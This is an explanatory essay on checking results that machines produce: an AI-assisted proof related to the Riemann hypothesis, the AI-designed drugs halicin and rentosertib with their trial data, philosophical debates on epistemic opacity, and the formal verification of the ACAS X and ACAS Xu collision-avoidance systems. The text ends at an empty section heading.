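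Two of the manuscripts concerned a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Nobody had proved this. Norton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, explains that one manuscript claimed a limit of 7/8 and the other a weaker limit of 11/12. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the line at 1/2, the first limit would confine them to the strip between 1/8 and 7/8.

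These manuscripts were ordinary mathematical papers, and people checked them in the usual way. According to Norton, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but that he and others were still reviewing it. By then they had had it for more than two weeks. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's vastly longer proof in about a day.

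But people could learn from the shorter papers almost at once. According to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said within weeks that he had reduced OpenAI's 49-page argument to half a page. Another mathematician had a new idea for proving a result of the same kind and gave it to GPT-6.1 Sol. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) records that the model produced the first proof and the author then improved it.

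### Whether a certified answer is what mathematicians wanted

The stated problem required only a correct proof. But almost every mathematician already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it changed few minds. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Radziwiłł as saying that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", and that the proof does not answer it at all.

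Nobody had written this wish into the problem because there had been little need to. Until recently, someone had to follow a proof to check it, so at least one person normally understood any checked proof. The proof of the four-colour theorem had partly separated checking from understanding, but a patient reader could still see why Appel and Haken's method worked. In November even Alpöge could not yet explain all of his own proof.

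Philosophers similarly disagree about what inquiry is for. Alvin Goldman, in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), treated true belief as the basic aim and judged methods by how well they produce it. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argued that grasping how facts fit together has value beyond knowing that each is true. The mathematicians disappointed by the proof are closer to Kvanvig. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes a 1994 essay in which William Thurston measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly, not by the number of theorems.

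Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, acknowledged the progress but said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, and compared it to strip-mining. A famous problem is useful partly because people who try and fail to solve it develop methods that work on other problems. If a machine supplies only the answer, people stop working on the problem and get no new methods in return.

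This worry is reasonable, but the proof contains an argument as well as an answer. Other people began to shorten and explain the argument within days, and its idea of using √*X* links in the chain may well be useful elsewhere. It is too early to say how much mathematicians will learn from the proof. Maynard thought it might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it properly.

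A true answer can also be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the generalized hypothesis. One is Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number *n* is prime, which tries a series of small numbers against *n*. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalized hypothesis holds, it is enough to try those up to 2(ln *n*)². For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 trials, whereas looking for factors one by one could take more than 10⁴⁹. Anyone who accepts the Lean proof can now rely on Miller's test without conditions, even if they don't understand the proof.

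The value of an answer without an explanation also depends on how uncertain people were beforehand. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to settle the Navier–Stokes problem either way, so they would have learned a good deal from a certified answer alone.

Some critics objected more to Alpöge's conduct than to the proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that he did not fully understand, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought he should have prepared an intelligible account first. Publishing early does leave the work of explanation to people who will get less credit for it, and Masullo lost the chance to finish his draft in private.

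Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. He did not dispute the critics' values, since he tells his own students that the goal is understanding. But he argued that a proof and the understanding of it are now quite different things, and wrote that "now the work on RH can begin." He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In this image, Alpöge had found the book with the proof in it and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way.

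Calegari's argument is stronger, at least for a proof that comes with a full certificate. If Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz could not have started working on the proof in November, and other mathematicians might have spent months on a problem he already knew was solved. The case for waiting would be much stronger if the code had not been checkable, because readers would then have needed his explanation to decide whether to believe him.

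The code lacks the knowledge that usually surrounds a proof, which Tao calls its "penumbra". Superinteressante explains that mathematicians spend months or years on approaches that fail, and so learn which steps matter and which are technical details. Some of this knowledge reaches the published paper because the author knows what to emphasise. Tao expects the Riemann proof to take time to digest, though he notes that it at least has a human author to consult. That author can explain why he chose the approach, but he, like everyone else, is still studying the code for the steps that Claude supplied.

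The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider the prize until well after the kernels have finished checking the proof. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

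## Drugs found by machine learning and tested in patients

Software such as Lean can check a proof, but researchers have to test a medicine by giving it to patients and comparing them with similar patients who did not receive it. These trials take years and can harm people. Machine learning can suggest which molecules are worth testing, often through calculations that no person can follow.

### Halicin

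An early success was halicin, a possible antibiotic that Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported in 2020. They tested whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then trained a neural network on the results. The network represented each molecule as atoms joined by bonds and learned which structures tended to stop growth. It could then score untested molecules on how likely they were to do the same.

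The group first used it on the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 compounds according to *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design*. They tested the 99 compounds with the highest scores, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli* from growing. Nearly half of these predictions were wrong, but each error led only to an extra laboratory test.

Halicin was one of the 51. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*, it differs in structure from conventional antibiotics and disrupts the difference in acidity across a bacterium's membrane. The researchers learned how it works from experiments on bacteria, not from the network. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* reports that halicin also worked in mice, including against a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics. A search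 of more than 107 million other molecules led to eight more antibacterial compounds.

### How AI helped to find rentosertib

Unlike halicin, rentosertib has been tested in patients. It is a possible treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, put median survival without treatment at two to three years. The standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the disease but do not reverse it.

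Developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body for the drug to act on. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib, looked for one with an AI system called PandaOmics. It combined data from patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications, then used several methods to rank genes by how promising they looked. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for new targets that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

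The company had tested these methods by training them on data from before a certain date and checking whether they predicted which targets drug companies pursued afterwards. But drug companies often pursue targets that turn out not to help patients, so a system could do well on this test and still choose poor targets.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that connected TNIK with processes that drive fibrosis, including a study in which another TNIK inhibitor counteracted a fibrosis-related change in lung cancer cells. They claim only that nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating this disease. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes Zuojun Xu, who leads the clinical trials, as saying that TNIK had never been linked to fibrosis, which is an overstatement.

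A second AI system, Chemistry42, then designed molecules to block TNIK. The researchers chose the pocket on the enzyme that the molecules should fit, a point where they should form a hydrogen bond, and a cavity they should fill. Chemists made and tested the most promising suggestions. The first good ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down quickly. Further rounds of design produced rentosertib, about 18 months after the search for a target began.

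In mice with chemically damaged lungs, the lowest dose of the drug reduced the scarred area by more than half compared with untreated mice, and higher doses reduced it by more than three quarters. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

### The phase 2a trial

A phase 2a trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe and shows early signs of working. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which treatment. Patients could continue their standard medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

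| Treatment | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

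The difference between the groups is 118.7 ml, with a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to 250 ml, based on a rough calculation from the two groups' intervals. The result is encouraging but just compatible with no benefit. The 60 mg group also did best of the three doses, and the best of several results is often partly due to luck.

*Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports a much larger gain, 187.8 ml, among patients who were not taking standard drugs for the disease. This figure deserves little weight because it comes from part of a group of 18 patients.

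AJMC describes the drug as safe and well tolerated, which seems generous. Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, although chance could easily produce a difference this large. Buntz reports that seven patients in the trial stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, and that four of them were also taking nintedanib. Only 67% of the 60 mg group completed treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. The lower completion rate also makes the lung results harder to interpret, since patients who stay in a trial may be healthier than those who leave.

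### Phase 3 and other AI-designed drugs

A larger trial should settle much of this uncertainty. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a randomised, double-blind trial that will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will run at 47 centres in China and will mainly measure how much forced vital capacity patients lose in a year. The company announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if things go well. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* advises caution until formal results are available, because the news of the trial comes from the company and a trial registry.

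Other AI-assisted drugs have done less well. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested the approach had little effect. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules (88%) succeeded in phase 1, compared with the industry's historical 40–65%. About 40% of a smaller group succeeded in phase 2, which Buntz says is roughly the usual rate.

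These numbers are small, but the pattern makes some sense. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug and how their bodies absorb it, which depends heavily on the molecule's chemistry. Phase 2 begins to test whether acting on the target helps patients, which may be much harder to predict.

### What a blinded trial can judge

A randomised trial compares groups that differ, apart from chance, only in the treatment they receive. Blinding keeps people's expectations from affecting the results. Blinding matters for forced vital capacity because patients who believe they are taking a powerful new drug may blow harder during the test. Neither randomisation nor blinding depends on how the molecule was found, so the trial would work equally well if a chemist had found rentosertib without machine learning.

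The trial is also hard for a search to exploit. Thompson's evolved circuit came to depend on the chip because the search tested every candidate on it. PandaOmics and Chemistry42 chose the target and designed the molecule before any patient had taken rentosertib, so they could not have fitted the drug to flaws in the trial.

Trial results are sometimes wrong, so a solver's record still matters a little after a drug passes. Suppose a phase 3 trial passes 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that do not. If half of a company's candidates work, about 97% of those that pass will work. If only one in ten works, the figure falls to 80%.

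A small, short trial can easily miss rare or delayed harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 50, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the 54 patients who took rentosertib would have had it. All the patients also lived in China and had similar ethnic backgrounds, so the results may not apply to other populations. A separate phase 2a trial, planned for 60 adults in the United States, could help show whether they do.

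A trial also cannot show why a drug works. Rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase in the company's tests, but it also blocks several others that are involved in fibrosis. If the phase 3 trial succeeds, the benefit could come partly from blocking the other kinases. PandaOmics might therefore have led the company to a good drug despite picking the wrong target.

One successful drug would not show that AI is better than other ways of finding drugs. *Computer-aided drug discovery* warns against treating the AI-assisted drugs now in trials as evidence that AI improves success rates. It notes that all of them also needed extensive chemistry, pharmacology and experimental work.

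### Opacity in discovery

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in a 2004 discussion of computer simulations, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026). He was concerned with simulations that have too many steps for anyone to inspect. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes his more general 2009 definition. A process is opaque to a person at any time when they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the parts that matter to what they can know from it. The same process can therefore be opaque to a patient but not to an engineer, and can become less opaque as people study it.

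In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a narrower definition, under which a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification. The difference matters for rentosertib because nobody can follow every calculation that led Chemistry42 to the molecule, but other researchers can examine the laboratory tests, animal studies and trials that make up the case for giving it to patients.

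Eamon Duede makes a similar argument in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) by distinguishing discovery from justification. He holds that a neural network's opacity does no harm when the network only suggests what to investigate and independent evidence supports the result.

This seems right about whether a drug works, but opacity can still do harm by affecting which drugs researchers test. Trials are expensive, and a system with a hidden bias would leave some good treatments untested without anyone noticing. For example, a method that ranks genes by their known connections will tend to favour genes that scientists have already studied heavily. The developers of PandaOmics knew about this bias and tried to correct for it, which they could not have done if it had been hidden from them.

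Alex John London adds that doctors have never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and that they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. He thinks carefully testing a medical AI system's accuracy matters more than requiring it to be explainable.

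A convincing explanation of why a drug should work can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a large randomised trial, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo. Patients would have been better off with a drug that had passed a trial, even if no one could explain how it worked.

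Knowing how a drug works is still useful when something goes wrong. If doctors knew how rentosertib affects the liver, they could perhaps predict which patients should avoid it. London's examples show that people can reasonably accept a treatment without an explanation, but they don't show that people should stop looking for one.

### Computational reliabilism

A machine's opacity is harder to ignore if nobody can test its output separately. For such cases, Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, proposes *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm gives true outputs most of the time.

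People judge an algorithm's reliability by what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some concern its technical performance, such as its accuracy on test data. Others concern the scientific practice around it, such as the skill of the people who build and use it and whether a scientific community has scrutinised it. He compares this to trusting a microscope. Its makers relied on the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject the users' reports.

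Durán thinks that accuracy alone is not enough. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Guessing would score 0.5. Durán misreads the 0.954 as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time.

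Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, argued that the difference was probably smiling rather than criminality. Durán's broader indicators would have helped, because anyone who knew the relevant science would have doubted that faces reveal criminality.

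The main objection to reliabilism is that an algorithm may be reliable on past cases but not on new ones. Durán partly anticipates this by defining reliability as a tendency to give true outputs, not just a good track record. This is the right definition, but people can't observe a tendency directly. They have to infer it from past cases and background knowledge, so they may not be able to tell whether an algorithm is reliable.

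The problem is especially serious in drug discovery, because researchers often want molecules that are unlike known ones. Halicin's unusual structure made it interesting, but it also made the network's record on ordinary antibiotics a weaker reason to trust its prediction about halicin. Stokes and colleagues could test halicin on bacteria in a dish, so they did not need to trust the prediction.

Doboszewski and Elder are more cautious about opaque methods. They argue that astronomers should trust machine learning to produce images of black holes only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. With such checks, they see little need to make the machine learning explainable. This condition is sensible, and it partly addresses the objection about new cases, provided that people keep checking the results as new cases arrive.

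### One molecule or a decision about every patient

The Chemistry42 software had to propose rentosertib only once, and the researchers could then test the molecule for as long as they liked without considering the software. If the drug passes its trials, every later patient will receive the same molecule, and the manufacturer can test each batch to confirm this.

An AI system that advises on every patient produces a new answer each time, so doctors cannot test each answer in a trial before deciding whether to follow it. They can only test the system as a whole, for example by randomly assigning some hospitals to use it and comparing their patients with those elsewhere. Such a trial could show that patients do better on average when doctors use the system. But if the system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 99% of them right, it still makes 1,000 mistakes, and nobody knows in advance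 which decisions will be wrong.

A system's average score on earlier patients can also be a poor guide to how well it will work at another hospital. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used system that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same measure that Wu and Zhang used. At the University of Michigan's hospital it scored 0.63 and missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

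Müller points out that many machine learning systems also change as they receive new data or feedback. The system that treats a patient in December may therefore differ from the one that passed a trial in January. If a company altered rentosertib's structure, regulators would treat the result as a new drug and ask for new evidence.

The same pill can help one patient and damage another's liver, and a drug trial, like a trial of a machine-learning system, gives only an average. A system whose developers never update it is more like a drug than one that keeps learning. But even a fixed system can be given a combination of symptoms that nobody tested, and its answer may be badly wrong in a way that no earlier result would suggest.

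Hospitals can reduce the risk by testing each new version before they use it and comparing its advice with what later happens to patients. They can also check it against the records of their own past patients, which would have exposed the sepsis system's weakness. These precautions have to continue as long as the system is in use, whereas most drug testing takes place before the drug goes on sale.

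People also need reasons for decisions about individuals, and a trial cannot provide them. Müller gives the example of a patient who asks why a system assigned a donor organ to someone else. He argues that the patient wants a justification, not just a description of what caused the decision. Even if the hospital showed that its system saves more lives than any alternative, the patient could still reasonably ask whether the system had used the wrong blood type.

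## Aircraft collision avoidance computed by machine

ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, takes its advice from a table that a computer calculates before the aircraft takes off. Engineers can therefore examine the advice itself as well as the system's average record, even though the system must handle situations that nobody has seen before. Hospitals, by contrast, cannot check beforehand what a medical AI system will advise for each new patient.

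### From rules to costs

Collisions over California killed 144 people in 1978 and 82 in 1986. Congress then required airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend but never to turn. Large aircraft worldwide now carry such a system, usually TCAS II.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes TCAS, which engineers wrote as a set of rules. The system assumes that both aircraft will keep flying straight, and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both figures are small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and chooses the direction that leaves more room. It then picks the gentlest climb or descent that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Many other rules deal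 with inaccurate sensors, varying pilot responses and encounters with several aircraft.

Pilots do not always respond as the designers of the rules assumed. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, Germany, and TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented the collision by instructing the second crew to climb, but its rules did not allow it to reverse its advice in that situation. Engineers later added a rule for such cases, but Kochenderfer and colleagues think that only a fundamental redesign can make the system robust.

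The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded that redesign, called ACAS X, since 2008, according to SKYbrary's *ACAS X* (2025). Engineers model how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, including a range of response times, instead of writing rules about when to warn the pilot. They then give each outcome a penalty, which is very high for a near collision and low for an alert, with extra penalties for reversing or strengthening earlier advice. A computer works out which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

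For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 5 for an alert, and an alert cuts the risk of a collision by 90%. These numbers are invented.

| Risk without an alert | Expected cost of staying silent | Expected cost of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 | 5 + 0.0002 × 10,000 = 7 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0003 × 10,000 = 3 | 5 + 0.00003 × 10,000 = 5.3 |

The system gives an alert in the first case but not in the second, even though an alert would have made the second case safer too. With these penalties, it gives an alert once the risk reaches about 1 in 1,800. If the engineers doubled the penalty for an alert, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 900. The computer finds the best advice for a given set of penalties, but people must decide how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one collision.

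Waiting can also have a lower expected cost. Suppose that the risk is again 0.002, but that in one second it will either vanish, with 80% probability, or rise to 0.01, with 20% probability. If it rises, an alert will come a little late and cut the risk only to 0.0015, for a cost of 5 + 15 = 20. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 7 for an immediate alert.

To take account of such choices, the computer uses a method called dynamic programming, which works backwards in time:

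1. It divides the possible situations into a grid of positions and speeds, with as many as 10 million combinations.
2. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and gives a high cost to every situation in which they collide.
3. It moves back one step. For each situation, it calculates the cost of every possible piece of advice, which is the cost of giving it plus the average cost of the situations that could follow, weighted by their probabilities.
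4. It records the cheapest advice and its cost, then moves back another step.

The number of possible flight paths exceeds the number of particles in the universe, but the computer only has to calculate one step ahead at a time. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that a desktop computer could produce the table of advice in about ten minutes. During a flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft once a second and looks up the advice in the table.

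The result surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it is sometimes best to delay the alert until it becomes clear which one will end up higher, which TCAS does not do. Once the engineers had seen the delay, they understood why it made sense. An early alert might send the aircraft the wrong way and have to be reversed.

People can follow the procedure that produces the table, unlike the workings of most neural networks. But the table has far too many entries for a person to check them all, which was also the problem with Appel and Haken's calculations for the four-colour theorem.

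### Simulated encounters

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X on recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given alerts. Near collisions are too rare for such recordings to give a good estimate of the risk, so the team also generated encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic. Other simulations covered particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, and very unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve.

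Safety was measured as the risk of a near collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the risk without one. This ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 10,000 near collisions that would happen without a system, about 896 would happen with TCAS and about 480 with ACAS X. The ACAS X figure is 46% lower, although the article gives the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another.

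ACAS X also gave fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. When two aircraft flew level and 500 feet apart in height, which is a normal procedure, alerts fell from 42,079 to 18,598. But during approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The table was the best one for the model, but the model didn't include these approaches, which pilots cared about. The designers had left them out because they are rarely dangerous unless someone makes a mistake.

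The team tested and adjusted the system in six rounds, using the same kinds of simulation each time. This improved the system, but it also made the simulations part of the search for a design, as can happen when an evolved design is checked repeatedly. A test on new encounters would therefore be more convincing.

The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes something closer to this, comparing TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The model that generated these encounters drew on European radar data, but it was adapted from an American model developed by Lincoln Laboratory, where Kochenderfer and colleagues worked on ACAS X. The two sets of tests could therefore share some mistaken assumptions about how aircraft behave.

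For the first flight test of ACAS X, planned for 2013, the FAA intended to put the new logic into existing TCAS equipment, so that any difference in performance would come from the logic alone. Flight tests can show whether the system runs on real hardware and whether pilots find its alerts acceptable, but there could never be enough of them to measure the risk of a rare collision.

### Proving when the advice is safe

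Simulations also leave gaps between the encounters they test. *Formal verification* is meant to close these gaps by proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied it to ACAS X while the FAA was still developing the system.

The researchers wanted to prove that no near collision occurs, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. No system can guarantee this, since two aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. The researchers therefore worked out a "safe region" for each piece of advice, containing all the positions of the other aircraft for which the advice would prevent a near collision.

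Take the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, when the two aircraft are flying directly towards each other. If the pilot starts to climb at once, the lowest path that still follows the advice is a curve, as the aircraft picks up vertical speed, and then a straight line. Call the height on this path after *t* seconds *H*(*t*). The other aircraft starts at a distance *r*, approaches at a speed *c* and has a height of *h*(*t*). It is in the safe region if, at every moment,

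|*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *h*(*t*) < *H*(*t*) − 100

The other aircraft must always be more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path. If the pilot climbs faster than the advice requires, the gap only grows. The researchers also worked out safe regions for pilots who respond late, allowing for any vertical acceleration up to a limit during the delay.

They then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions, to prove that these regions are safe. As long as ACAS X gives advice only when the other aircraft is in the matching region, no near collision can happen in the model. The proof does not depend on how the table was produced, so the same regions can be used to check later versions or a different system.

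In the last step, a computer compared the regions with the table's advice at 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and earlier advice. With a pilot delay of three seconds, either the advice was safe or no advice would have been in 97.7% of them. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, in which the table's advice could lead to a near collision and different advice would have been safe.

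In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 4,000 feet ahead, 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance between them is shrinking by 180 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart. When they pass, after about 22 seconds, the first aircraft is roughly 1,000 feet higher. But the table's advice to the first pilot is not to climb. If the pilot obeys immediately, the first aircraft levels off about 155 feet above its starting height, and the second is about 89 feet above that same height when they pass, leaving a gap of only 66 feet.

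The researchers traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve them. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an earlier study of head-on encounters by the same group (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues), had also found cases in which the advice seemed to cause a near collision. The developers had already discovered some of those problems through simulation, which suggests that simulation and formal verification are useful checks on each other.

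The 2.3% figure does not mean that ACAS X would fail in 2.3% of encounters. The comparison weighted every combination equally, however rare it is in practice. It also assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second and would have corrected many of the counterexamples.

The 97.7% figure also does not mean that the remaining advice is safe in real flight, because the model assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft flying straight at a constant speed. The comparison covered only the points on the grid, but ACAS X blends the values of neighbouring points when an aircraft is between them. Jeannin and colleagues show that this blend can produce advice that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

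Even so, this is a stronger check than one that reuses the designers' own model. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) calculated how likely various undesirable events were in a simplified version of that model. Jeannin and colleagues point out that such an analysis inherits many of the model's assumptions. If the designers had misjudged how aircraft move, both the table and the check could be wrong in the same way.

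*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxes one of the strictest assumptions of earlier work by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre too. It proves that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision, but not that ACAS X will recommend one.

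Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, added it to international standards through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). The European Union (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh over 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers to have a collision avoidance system. An airline can meet this requirement with either the latest TCAS logic, which uses rules that engineers wrote, or ACAS Xa, which uses a table that a computer calculated.

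### A neural network for drones

The European requirement does not apply to drones, which have their own version of the system, ACAS Xu. It tells them to turn left or right instead of climbing or descending. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft computers. Developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together needed less than 3 megabytes.

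The networks use much less memory than a table, but they are harder to check. A table has a finite number of entries, while a network gives an answer for every possible combination of distances, angles and speeds. The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation the simulations did not cover.

Each network has 300 internal nodes. A node multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the node passes it on. Otherwise it passes on zero. Engineers call this rule a ReLU and write it as max(0, *x*).

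To prove that a network has some property, Katz and colleagues search for an input that violates it. If they can show that none exists, the property holds. The search would be easy if they knew which nodes were passing on zero, because everything else in the network is linear arithmetic. The simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s, can solve such problems. But with 300 nodes, each of which may or may not pass on zero, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

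The Reluplex method avoids trying most of these combinations. It lets nodes break the max(0, *x*) rule temporarily while it looks for a solution, then corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a node on and one with it off, only if it has to correct that node repeatedly. It also uses the limits on the inputs to rule out cases. For example, suppose someone wants to prove that the output of a tiny network that calculates max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1. Since *x* cannot be negative, the second node always gives zero and the output is just *x*. This proves the property without considering the other combinations.

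Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The networks give the lowest score to the best advice. The advice "clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
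| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| The same, if it is directly ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
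| Four further properties, each for a particular type of encounter | 1 each | All proved |

Two of the properties were false. The developers accepted the 35 failures of one, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. For the other, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Both decisions seem reasonable, but the first shows that a proof may fail because of a fault in the specification rather than the network.

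The proofs also have a technical weakness because Reluplex rounds numbers to save time. It monitors the rounding errors but cannot guarantee that they never affect a result. The researchers suggested that future versions could produce proofs for other software to check, as people do with a proof assistant.

A more serious problem is that the ten properties don't include avoiding a collision. Each concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. If another aircraft were straight ahead, a network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" would never output "clear of conflict", but the drone might hardly turn.

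Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. They worked backwards from collisions and found that the system's own advice could lead to them. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result may not apply to later versions. Still, it shows that proofs of other properties give little assurance if nobody has proved that the system prevents collisions.

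### Progress since Reluplex

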